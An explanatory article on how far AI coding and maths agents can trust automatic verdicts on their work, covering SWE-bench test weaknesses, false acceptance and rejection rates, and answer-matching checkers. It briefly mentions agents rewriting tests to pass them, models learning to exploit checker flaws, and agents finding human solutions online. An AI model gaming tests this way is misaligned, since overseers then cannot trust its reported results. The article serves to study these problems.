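# When an agent can trust an automatic verdict on its own work: test suites, checkable outcomes and LLM judges

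## How an agent gets a verdict on its work and learns from it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands or clicking through a website, and reading the results. Many agents also learn from their own attempts, so that what happened on one task changes how they handle the next. To do this, they need some way to tell which attempts worked. People can judge the attempts, but a single training step for a coding agent may use well over a hundred. Few developers can pay people to judge that many, so most developers leave the decision to a program or another language model. The pass-or-fail decision is called a *verdict*, and whatever makes it is called a *checker*, or a *verifier* in much of the literature.

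A verdict is a proxy for the *true outcome*, which is whether the attempt did what the task required. When the two differ, an agent that learns from the verdict learns something false and may repeat the mistake in many later tasks.

### From a bug report to an update

Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, trained a coding agent to fix bugs in existing software projects. One of their cases comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. When a user adds a certain kind of array to an Astropy table, the library converts it into a special wrapper. The bug report discusses ending this conversion, with a warning to users first and a new default later. The agent receives the report and a copy of the code. It can then read files, edit them and run commands, up to a limit of 100 interactions. The record of everything it observes and does is its *trajectory*, which ends in a patch, the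 set of edits it submits.

The checker runs two sets of tests on the patched code. Target tests check whether the reported problem is fixed, and regression tests check whether things that worked before still work. The result is 1 if the patch passes both sets and 0 otherwise. In the Astropy case, Liufu and colleagues compared two agents trained in different ways, and the first patch from each failed the target tests.

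During training, an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses that number to change the model's weights, the billions of parameters that determine its behaviour. The agent makes eight separate attempts at the same bug, and GRPO compares each verdict with the average of the other seven. If two attempts pass, each is about 0.86 above the average of the other seven, and each failing attempt is about 0.29 below. After rescaling these differences, GRPO makes the text the model wrote in the passing attempts more likely and the text in the failing ones less likely. If all eight attempts get the same verdict, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

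This reward is coarse because a single bit covers the whole trajectory, including any wrong turns in a successful one. *CodeLift* (2026) describes the all-or-nothing test reward as a standard way to train software agents, but objects that it erases the differences between partly correct patches. The more important problem for trust is that the reward depends on whether the patch passes the tests, not on whether it is correct, so training reinforces a broken patch that passes as strongly as a good one.

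### Four uses of a verdict

The simplest alternatives to training on a verdict are to choose among attempts or to try again. *TestGRAD* (2026) has several agents write patches for the same issue, then generates tests and runs every candidate against them to pick the one to submit. Liufu and colleagues respond to a failed verdict by restoring the code to its original state and starting another attempt, in which the agent sees its failed patch and the test output. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, their agent passed 41.7% on the first attempt, 52.8% within two and 70.7% within eleven. These figures need some care because the tests that scored the final patch also determined when the agent stopped, and an agent fixing a new bug would not normally have that help. Feedback also doesn't help every agent. Before training on failed attempts, their model repaired 11.6%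 of its failures when it saw the feedback and 13.7% when it tried afresh. After that training, it repaired 19.0% with feedback and 17.0% without.

If a verdict used this way is wrong, the user gets a bad patch or the agent wastes an attempt, but the error does not carry over to the agent's next task.

Training the weights differs in that what the model learns stays with it on every later task. This is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as replacing costly human labels with automated checkers. FC-SWE gives a small illustration of why the reward must go to the attempt that earned it. In one variant, a failed first attempt received the reward of the successful retry that followed it. The share of failures that the trained agent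 could later repair fell from 20.4% to 17.7%, though this comparison rests on one evaluation run per variant.

An agent can also keep its experience as text. This *memory* is stored outside the model's weights, and the system shows parts of it to the model on later tasks. Synapse, an earlier system for computer control, stores past trajectories and presents them as examples. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) gives Reflexion as another case, in which verbal feedback on one trial is used in later ones. If a system stores only successes, the verdict determines what enters memory.

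The remaining use is to *distil* a general rule or skill from the episode. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads each finished trajectory and writes at most three short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The system instructs the model to explain why the approach worked if the verdict was "success", or what went wrong and how to prevent it if the verdict was "failure", so a wrong verdict can lead the model to recommend a mistake. The system adds new items to the collection without any pruning and copies the relevant ones into the agent's instructions when a similar task comes up. The method still helps on average. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model of 2025, it raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 34.2% to 38.8%.

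What an agent learns from a verdict can persist in its weights, its memories or distilled rules. *ENGRAM* (2026) separates methods that update the acting model's weights from methods that keep external experience, skills or prompts, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) adds tools and the agent's architecture to the list of things that feedback can change. A wrong verdict is harder to undo once it has changed the weights, because the bad update mixes with thousands of others, whereas a developer who finds a bad rule in a text file can delete it. However, a stored rule can spread beyond the task it came from more readily than a stored episode, because it is written to apply generally.

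### Three kinds of checker

A test suite runs the agent's work and checks how it behaves. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a paper on agents that combine coding with use of the application on screen, the scoring system starts from a clean copy of the code, transfers only the edits that the task permits, rebuilds the application and runs the task's tests. It rejects changes to protected evaluation or build files, because an agent that could rewrite the tests could pass them without fixing the bug. A patch that does not compile or that fails even one requirement scores zero.

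Other tasks have a *checkable outcome*, a result that a fixed program can compare with something known in advance. For mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues use a program that extracts the final answer from a marked box and tests whether it equals the reference number. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an attempt succeeds if the agent's final output or the site's final state matches a goal set beforehand. Proofs written in a formal language also have a checkable outcome, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

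Many tasks have neither tests nor a reference answer. For these, developers use an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to decide whether the attempt succeeded. The judge in ReasoningBank receives the user's request, the agent's actions, the final state of the webpage and the agent's reply. Its instructions distinguish between tasks that involve finding information, reaching a page or changing content, and give advice on what to look for. For example, if the user wanted the most-searched items in a shop, the agent should have sorted the items by number of searches. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with "success" or "failure". Ouyang and colleagues use the same underlying model for the judge and the agent.

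### What a pass is worth

A checker can make two kinds of error. The *false acceptance rate*, *a*, is the share of failed attempts that it passes. The *false rejection rate*, *r*, is the share of successful attempts that it fails. Cai and colleagues define the same quantities as the false positive and false negative rates of a noisy channel between the true reward and the observed one. Once a patch has passed, the agent needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the *precision of a pass*, the share of passed attempts that truly succeeded, and neither rate gives it directly. Rao, Yu and colleagues, whose data appear below, use "false-positive rate" both for *a* and for the share of passes that are wrong, though these two quantities can differ greatly.

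If an agent succeeds on 30% of its tasks, and its checker passes 20% of failures (*a*) and rejects 10% of successes (*r*), then in 100 attempts the checker passes 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures. About a third of its 41 passes are wrong.

If the same agent attempts harder tasks, on which it succeeds 5% of the time, and the checker stays the same, 100 attempts produce an average of 5 successes and 95 failures. The checker passes an average of 4.5 of the successes and 19 of the failures, so about four in five of its passes are now wrong. The table gives the figures per 1,000 attempts and adds an easy set of tasks for comparison.

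| Agent's success rate | True successes passed | Failures passed | Passes that are wrong | Fails that are wrong | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 40 | 5% | 33% | 88% |
| 30% | 270 | 140 | 34% | 5% | 83% |
| 5% | 45 | 190 | 81% | under 1% | 80.5% |

The overall accuracy in the last column can be misleading, because it hardly changes between the 30% row and the 5% row even though a pass becomes much less reliable. A checker described as "over 80% accurate" could fit either row. A *fail* verdict becomes more reliable as tasks get harder, which matters for systems that also learn from failures.

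With *p* for the agent's success rate, the general formula is

precision = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

The calculation is easier with odds. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives from Bayes' rule that a pass multiplies the odds of success by (1 − *r*)/*a*. For the checker above, this factor is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so a pass turns odds of 30 to 70 into 27 to 14, and odds of 5 to 95 into 4.5 to 19. When *a* and *r* add up to 1, the factor is 1 and a pass carries no information.

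The formula also shows that, on the hard tasks, reducing false acceptances can improve precision far more than reducing false rejections. Eliminating false rejections would raise precision only from 19% to 21%. To make a pass as trustworthy as it was at a 30% success rate, the false acceptance rate would have to drop from 20% to about 2.5%.

Real data show the same pattern, if less cleanly. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to get at least one pass and one fail from the checker. Human experts then re-examined a sample of the passes. They judged 28% wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Wrong solutions to harder problems may also be more convincing, so some of the rise could come from a higher *a*. The study does not separate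 the two effects.

Weaker agents run into the same problem on the same tasks. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took programs that had passed the ordinary tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them against much more extensive tests. The weaker models' passes proved wrong more often, mainly on a subset of tasks with poor tests. The false acceptance rate *a* also depends on the agent, not only on the checker. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, finds on three coding benchmarks that it rises with the capability of the model that writes the code, so although stronger models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of their mistakes pass.

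Trying more often does not solve this problem. Under Iyengar's formula for repeated attempts, if an agent keeps trying until something passes, up to *N* attempts, its chance of submitting a correct solution is the precision of a pass multiplied by the chance that anything passes. Extra attempts raise only the second factor, so precision is the ceiling. On tasks of equal difficulty, the agent with the 30% success rate submits a correct patch 27% of the time with one attempt and 61% with five. It can never exceed 66%, although ten attempts will include at least one correct patch 97% of the time. At a 5% success rate, the ceiling is 19%. Stroebl and colleagues add a penalty for each wrong solution that passes, and find that the best number of attempts is then often below ten and sometimes zero.

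How far an agent can trust a verdict depends first on how often the checker errs and in which direction, since false acceptances cause most of the harm on hard tasks. It also depends on whether the checker and the agent tend to make the same mistakes. If they do, a value of *a* measured on another agent's failures will be too low for this one. The third factor is whether the agent can adapt to the checker. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on imperfect verdicts may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses rather than solve the task. The last factor is how long the verdict's effect lasts. A false pass that ends a round of retries spoils one patch, but if it is written into a rule or into the weights, it keeps affecting tasks that the checker never saw.

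## What passing a test suite shows, and what it leaves open

A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expected. A suite therefore checks a patch only on the inputs somebody thought to try, and only against the results they expected. A broken patch can pass if the suite omits an input that matters, and a patch that solves the task can fail if a test requires something the task never mentioned.

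### How a suite reaches its verdict

Most of the evidence on both errors comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects, and from SWE-bench Verified, its subset of 500. Each task starts from an *issue*, a reported problem that the project has since fixed. The fix came in a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, which included new code and new tests. SWE-bench hides both from the agent, keeping the code as the reference solution, or *gold patch*, and using the tests to score the agent's work.

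SWE-bench divides its tests into the same two groups as in the Astropy case. Target tests, called *fail-to-pass*, fail on the old code and pass once the original fix (the gold patch) is applied. Regression tests, called *pass-to-pass*, pass both before and after it. Both groups are needed, because an empty patch passes every pass-to-pass test, and a patch that fixes the bug by disabling a neighbouring feature may pass every fail-to-pass test.

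In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe passing these tests as necessary but insufficient for correctness, since a correct patch must pass them but an incorrect one may pass too. They trace this weakness to the tests' original purpose. A developer wrote them to confirm that one particular fix worked, and had no reason to anticipate the mistakes that dozens of AI agents would make on the same issue years later.

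Passing the tests is necessary for a correct solution only if the tests check nothing beyond what the issue describes, and for many tasks they check more.

### Wrong patches that pass

A small omission in a test can let a faulty patch pass, as happened with an issue in Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Seaborn's PolyFit, which fits a polynomial curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, needed to handle missing data. The developer's test covered only the case where both *x* and *y* have missing values. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that a patch from an IBM agent passes this test without resolving the issue. The patch drops the missing values from *x* and *y* separately, then stops with an error if the numbers of remaining values differ. The user therefore gets a curve when *x* and *y* are missing the same number of values, but an error when only *x* has a gap. Matching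 counts don't guarantee correct pairs either, because if *x* lacks its second value and *y* its third, the patch pairs the third *x* with the second *y*.

A single extra test, with values missing only from *x*, distinguishes this patch from the gold patch. UTBoost is a system for finding such tests automatically. It gives a language model the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the project's files, and the model narrows down where a new test belongs and then writes it. The system runs the new test on both the gold patch and the agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers read the test and the patches and decide whether the original suite was too weak. Because the gold patch supplies the expected result, nobody has to write a full specification of correct behaviour, but the method works only on problems that somebody has already solved.

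Yu and colleagues applied UTBoost to Verified and to SWE-bench Lite (another subset, with 300 tasks) and found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests on the 26 of these tasks in Verified, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. That percentage covers only tasks known to have weak tests, so it is a poor estimate of the error rate across the whole benchmark. Across both subsets, the researchers counted 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had recorded as passes.

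Some wrong patches passed because SWE-bench misread the test results, not because the tests were weak. SWE-bench reads the result of each test from a text log, and its log reader mishandled entries longer than one line. For one task in Django, a framework for building websites, it parsed the phrase "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Of the 169 wrong patches in Verified, 77 were found only by fixing the log reader. The program that collects the results is part of the checker, so an error in it can produce a wrong verdict even when the suite contains the right test.

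SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks behaviour covered by other test files. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on the patches from three coding tools that had passed on Verified. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed, which lowered the tools' success rates by 4.5 percentage points. Running all the existing tests takes more computing time but requires no new tests.

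Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look for errors that even the full suite misses. It searches for differences in behaviour between the agent's patch and the gold patch. It records how the project's own tests reach the changed code, then shows a language model both patches and the surrounding functions and asks it to write a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches.

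A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch may still be correct, because an issue often allows more than one reasonable behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the divergent patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. If the same share holds for the rest, about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, and the tools' success rates are about six percentage points too high.

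One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error when creating a point with ordinary integer coordinates, wrongly reporting that they were imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error and the tests passed, but it also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The gold patch repaired the check itself. Only a test that tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates can distinguish the two patches, and the original suite had no such test.

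SWE-ABS goes further by deliberately looking for weaknesses in the suite, in two stages. The first stage addresses coverage gaps, meaning code that the tests never run. The system identifies the lines that influence the patched code or depend on it, measures which of them the tests execute, and has a language model write tests for the rest. But a test can run a line without checking its result, so in the second stage the model writes patches that contain a subtle fault and still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each faulty patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. For every faulty patch that also passes the first-stage tests, the system adds a test that rejects it. Software engineers have long used a simpler form of this called mutation testing, where they plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them.

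Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened suites on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on Verified. The suites rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. The researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained wrong logic and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

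Most of this effect came from the first batch of model-written tests, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 10.3 points before either stage had improved the tests. The coverage stage increased the average drop to 11.3 points, and the faulty patches increased it to 14.6. Much of the weakness in SWE-bench's tests therefore seems to be that they check too little.

Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct. The researchers inspected the new tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some enforced details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests, and the 19.8% figure includes the corrected versions. Without those 53 tasks, the suites reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total.

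Even some of the approved tests are debatable. One Django issue was a request to change how the software passes a password to the PostgreSQL database. The gold patch first converts the password to text. Twenty-five agent patches skip this step and fail the new test, which supplies a password that is not text. Such a password would indeed cause a failure. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, was to reorganise existing code and did not mention passwords of other types, so a reviewer could reasonably call the new test too demanding.

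| Check applied to patches that had passed | Patches | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041, from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| All of the project's own tests (Wang and colleagues) | three tools | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff with manual review (Wang and colleagues) | three tools | about 11%, extrapolated |
| SWE-ABS, without the 53 tasks | 11,041, from 30 agents | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, with corrected tests | 11,041, from 30 agents | 19.8% |

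Rejection rates vary more because of how hard the researchers searched for faults than because of the patches themselves. UTBoost and SWE-ABS examined the same 11,041 patches, and one rejected twenty times as many as the other. An agent whose patch has passed a light check therefore can't infer much from the fact that the check found no more faults.

Every percentage in the table is the share of passes that were wrong, or one minus precision. The false acceptance rate *a* can be much higher. Suppose that SWE-ABS is right about every patch from the leading agent, and that the original tests rejected no correct patches. Then out of 100 tasks, the agent solves about 62 and fails 38, and the original tests pass nearly 17 of the failures. That makes *a* about 44%, although only 21% of the agent's passes are wrong. A weaker agent would probably have less reason to trust the same tests.

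Harder tasks do not come with better tests either. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages, SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, largely to remove unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 whose tests and descriptions seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many unfair tests had survived the review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject working solutions.

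In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. For example, one issue was a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show programmers' declared types in its diagrams. The original developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails because the import error stops the tests from running.

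In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues with the same function. The benchmark's description covers only the third, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI selected them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and such a group will contain a disproportionate number of tasks with unfair tests. About 82 of the audited tasks are flawed, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. This is a minimum, since some of the 362 tasks outside the audit may be unfair too. The 16% counts tasks, while the false rejection rate *r* counts rejected patches. The two can differ because a narrow test still accepts correct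 patches that happen to match the expected implementation.

When a model has seen a task or its solution in training, passing the tests is partly evidence of memory. SWE-bench draws on public code that language models are trained on, and OpenAI found signs that every leading model it examined had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentions that Django 4.1 may have introduced it.

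Another of OpenAI's examples is the Astropy issue on which Liufu and colleagues compared two trained agents. Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the lines of code that the original fix removed, including the comment above them. That fix deleted the automatic conversion, so an agent that chose the bug report's more cautious option of giving a warning first would presumably fail the tests.

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described a similar audit of the new benchmark. An automatic filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents examined each flagged task inside the project's own code, and a researcher made the final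 decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, and their judgements put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI counted tasks as "broken" if they led to false rejections or let incomplete fixes pass. False rejections happen when tests are too strict, or when the description omits something the tests require or points the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Incomplete fixes pass when the tests check too little. The engineers chose this as the main flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark. The agent-assisted review did so for less than half as many tasks (4.1%), which matters if developers hope to have agents audit test suites. The estimate of 30% may also be low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter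 had not flagged.

Fixing one kind of error can easily cause the other. Each test added to a suite may catch a wrong patch, but it may also require something the task left open, as happened in SWE-ABS's 53 tasks. Which error does more harm depends on what the agent does with the verdict. A strict suite is better for an agent that stores only its successes, but it does more harm to one that retries after a failure or writes down lessons from it. If that agent has already fixed the bug and the test requires a different function name, the feedback gives it a reason to abandon a working solution.

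### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

The maintainers who decide whether a change goes into a software project look at more than how the code behaves. METR's *Research Update* (2025) provides a first comparison between their standard and the tests'. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's work passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

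METR's staff then read 15 of the patches closely and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one did not correctly implement the main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on these tasks. Four patches are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

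METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addresses both weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had accepted them all at the time.

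On a second review, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that had once been accepted, so a maintainer's decision is also a noisy measure of the true outcome. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the share of those changes accepted on second review. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

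How much of this gap counts as checker error depends on the task. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The first two are false acceptances whatever the task was. Low quality is one only if the agent was supposed to produce a change that the project would accept, which tests can't check. Anyone measuring a suite's errors therefore has to decide beforehand whether "success" means working code or acceptable code. An agent that learns only from test verdicts gets no reward for making working code acceptable to the project.

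The models in METR's study had one attempt each and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after comments, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, so the gap may be smaller for later models.

The same study also checked for false rejections. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, on 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the two measured different things. OpenAI looked for unfair tests among the tasks that were hardest for o3 and asked whether a solution worked, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the patch. A maintainer may reject a patch that fixes the bug because of its style. The sample is also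 small, so the true rate could be well above one in 27.

### Tests the agent writes for itself

When an agent works on a new bug, there is usually no hidden test suite to score its fix. It can run the project's existing tests, but these mostly show whether it has broken something. To find out whether it has fixed the bug, it has to write a new test.

An agent that misreads an issue can make the same mistake in both its code and its test. If it takes the PolyFit issue to be about rows where *x* and *y* are both missing, it will write code for that case and then a test for it. The test will fail on the old code and pass on the new, as a good test would. More tests from the same agent may not help, because they start from the same understanding of the issue. When the code and the test share an error, a pass shows only that the code matches the agent's interpretation.

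An early measurement comes from *Reflexion* (2023), whose programming agent writes its own tests and uses at most six of them to check each program. The agent wrote short Python functions for two standard benchmarks. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. *Reflexion* calls this share a false positive rate, though that term usually means the share of wrong programs that pass. A pass was more than ten times as likely to be wrong on MBPP as on HumanEval, and the agent could not tell from its passes alone which rate applied.

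Real projects are much harder to test than single functions. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well current agents write tests for them. Earlier benchmarks for test writing mostly checked whether a new test fails on the buggy code and passes with the gold patch. *SWEPATCHTEST* also requires the agent's tests to accept other correct patches for the same issue and reject incorrect ones. It has 619 tasks with 82,579 patches from many models and agents, an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task.

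The table gives results for five of the agents. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the share of correct patches accepted divided by the share of wrong patches not rejected. By Aksu's odds rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by roughly this number.

| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right | Effect of a pass on the odds |
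|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% | × 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% | × 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% | × 4.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% | × 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% | × 3.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests catch the most wrong patches, but they also reject half of the correct ones. An agent that relied on them would often discard a good patch when choosing among several, or keep working on a finished job when deciding whether to stop. Still, for an agent that succeeds on 30% of its tasks, a pass from GPT-5.6 Sol's or Claude Opus 5's tests would raise the chance that a patch is correct to about two in three.

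Lu and colleagues give most weight to the fourth column, which counts tasks where the tests accept the gold patch and give the right verdict on every other patch. The best result is only 9.2%, but the measure is strict, since one error among about 130 patches fails a task, and the researchers had already removed the tasks that test-writing agents found consistently easy. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met the older criterion, failing on the buggy code and passing with the gold patch, on 59.3% of the tasks. On most of those tasks they still misjudged at least one other patch, so meeting the older criterion establishes little.

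One test suite for Caddy, a web server, makes both kinds of mistake. Caddy refused to start if a certain global setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests for this issue fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. But they ignore the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so they accept a patch that officially counts as wrong. They also require an error message when the setting is empty, which the official tests do not, so they reject a patch that officially counts as correct. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting.

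The first of these disagreements is hard to blame on the agent, and it points to a limit of the benchmark. Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests, and more than half of their tasks come from SWE-bench Pro. They used a language model and a manual review to exclude tasks with poor official tests, but the Caddy case suggests that some arbitrary requirements remain, so some of the measured errors will be errors in the labels.

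Agents can learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller open model on examples of test writing, selected by how well the resulting tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The share of tasks with every verdict right rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and the model's average success rate at fixing bugs on Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%. Much of the bug-fixing gain may come from the additional training examples rather than from how the researchers selected them. With equal amounts of data, examples selected only by the older gold-patch criterion gave 69.5%, and those selected by the stricter criteria gave 70.2%.

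The patches in SWEPatchTest come from many different models, so none of these figures measures the shared error separately. An agent that tests its own patches probably has a higher false acceptance rate than those in the table.

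## Outcomes checked against an answer, a system's state or a formal proof

An agent that writes its own tests can build its own misreading of the task into them. This risk is lower when someone has specified the correct result beforehand, such as the solution to an equation, the order that should appear in a shop's database or the theorem to prove. A program can then compare the agent's result with the required one. The verdict can still be wrong if the program rejects a correct result or the requirement is mistaken.

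### Matching a final answer

To grade a mathematics problem, a checker extracts the boxed answer, normalises it by removing differences that don't affect its meaning, such as extra spaces, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a checker that tests equivalence in three steps, accepting an answer if its text is identical to the reference, if the two numbers differ by no more than 0.01%, or if SymPy can show that the two expressions are equal.

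SymPy compares two expressions by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result. The difference between (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1 simplifies to zero, so they match. But the simplification is not exhaustive, so the difference between two equal expressions may not reduce to zero. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) therefore sends the answers that SymPy rejects to three language models, which decide by majority vote.

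Most errors by rule-based checkers are false rejections. The checker rejects any answer its rules don't recognise, and no set of rules covers every way to write a correct answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as a pair that is hard to match with rules. A wrong answer seldom passes, because the rules would have to treat it as equal to the reference.

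Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct after finding that they agreed closely with human judgements on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder dataset. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the more complex problems that only those models can solve. In Iyengar's coding results, the false acceptance rate rose with the model's ability instead.

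Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied rejected answers on a much larger scale. They had a smaller DeepSeek model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. The researchers showed these to two language models from different developers and counted a response as a false rejection if both models judged it correct. By this standard, 38.5% of the rejected responses were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

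This 38.5% is the share of fail verdicts that are wrong, not *r*, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or about a million in total. If the 774,000 or so responses that didn't fail all passed and were correct, the checker rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct responses, so *r* is about 10%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors, reports a similar 10.4% for a rule-based checker on another set of problems. The 38.5% is much higher because, on these assumptions, the model got few problems wrong.

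These errors also make training less efficient. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every attempt wrong on 50% of the problems, while the language models did so on only 35%. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt is marked wrong, so the model being trained could not learn from many hard problems that it had sometimes solved.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is TinyV, a small language model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. Training with it raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, from 51.8% to 54.5% on four benchmarks. Nearly all of this gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers built from problems with hard-to-check answers. On the other three, the score changed by little more than a point in either direction.

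Some false rejections have trivial causes. Xin rewrote nearly 5,000 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the answers. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop to an accepted answer could make it fail. Real models don't produce these variations at the same rates, so the figures are not estimates of *r*, but they show that a developer can change an agent's measured success rate by changing a setting in the checker.

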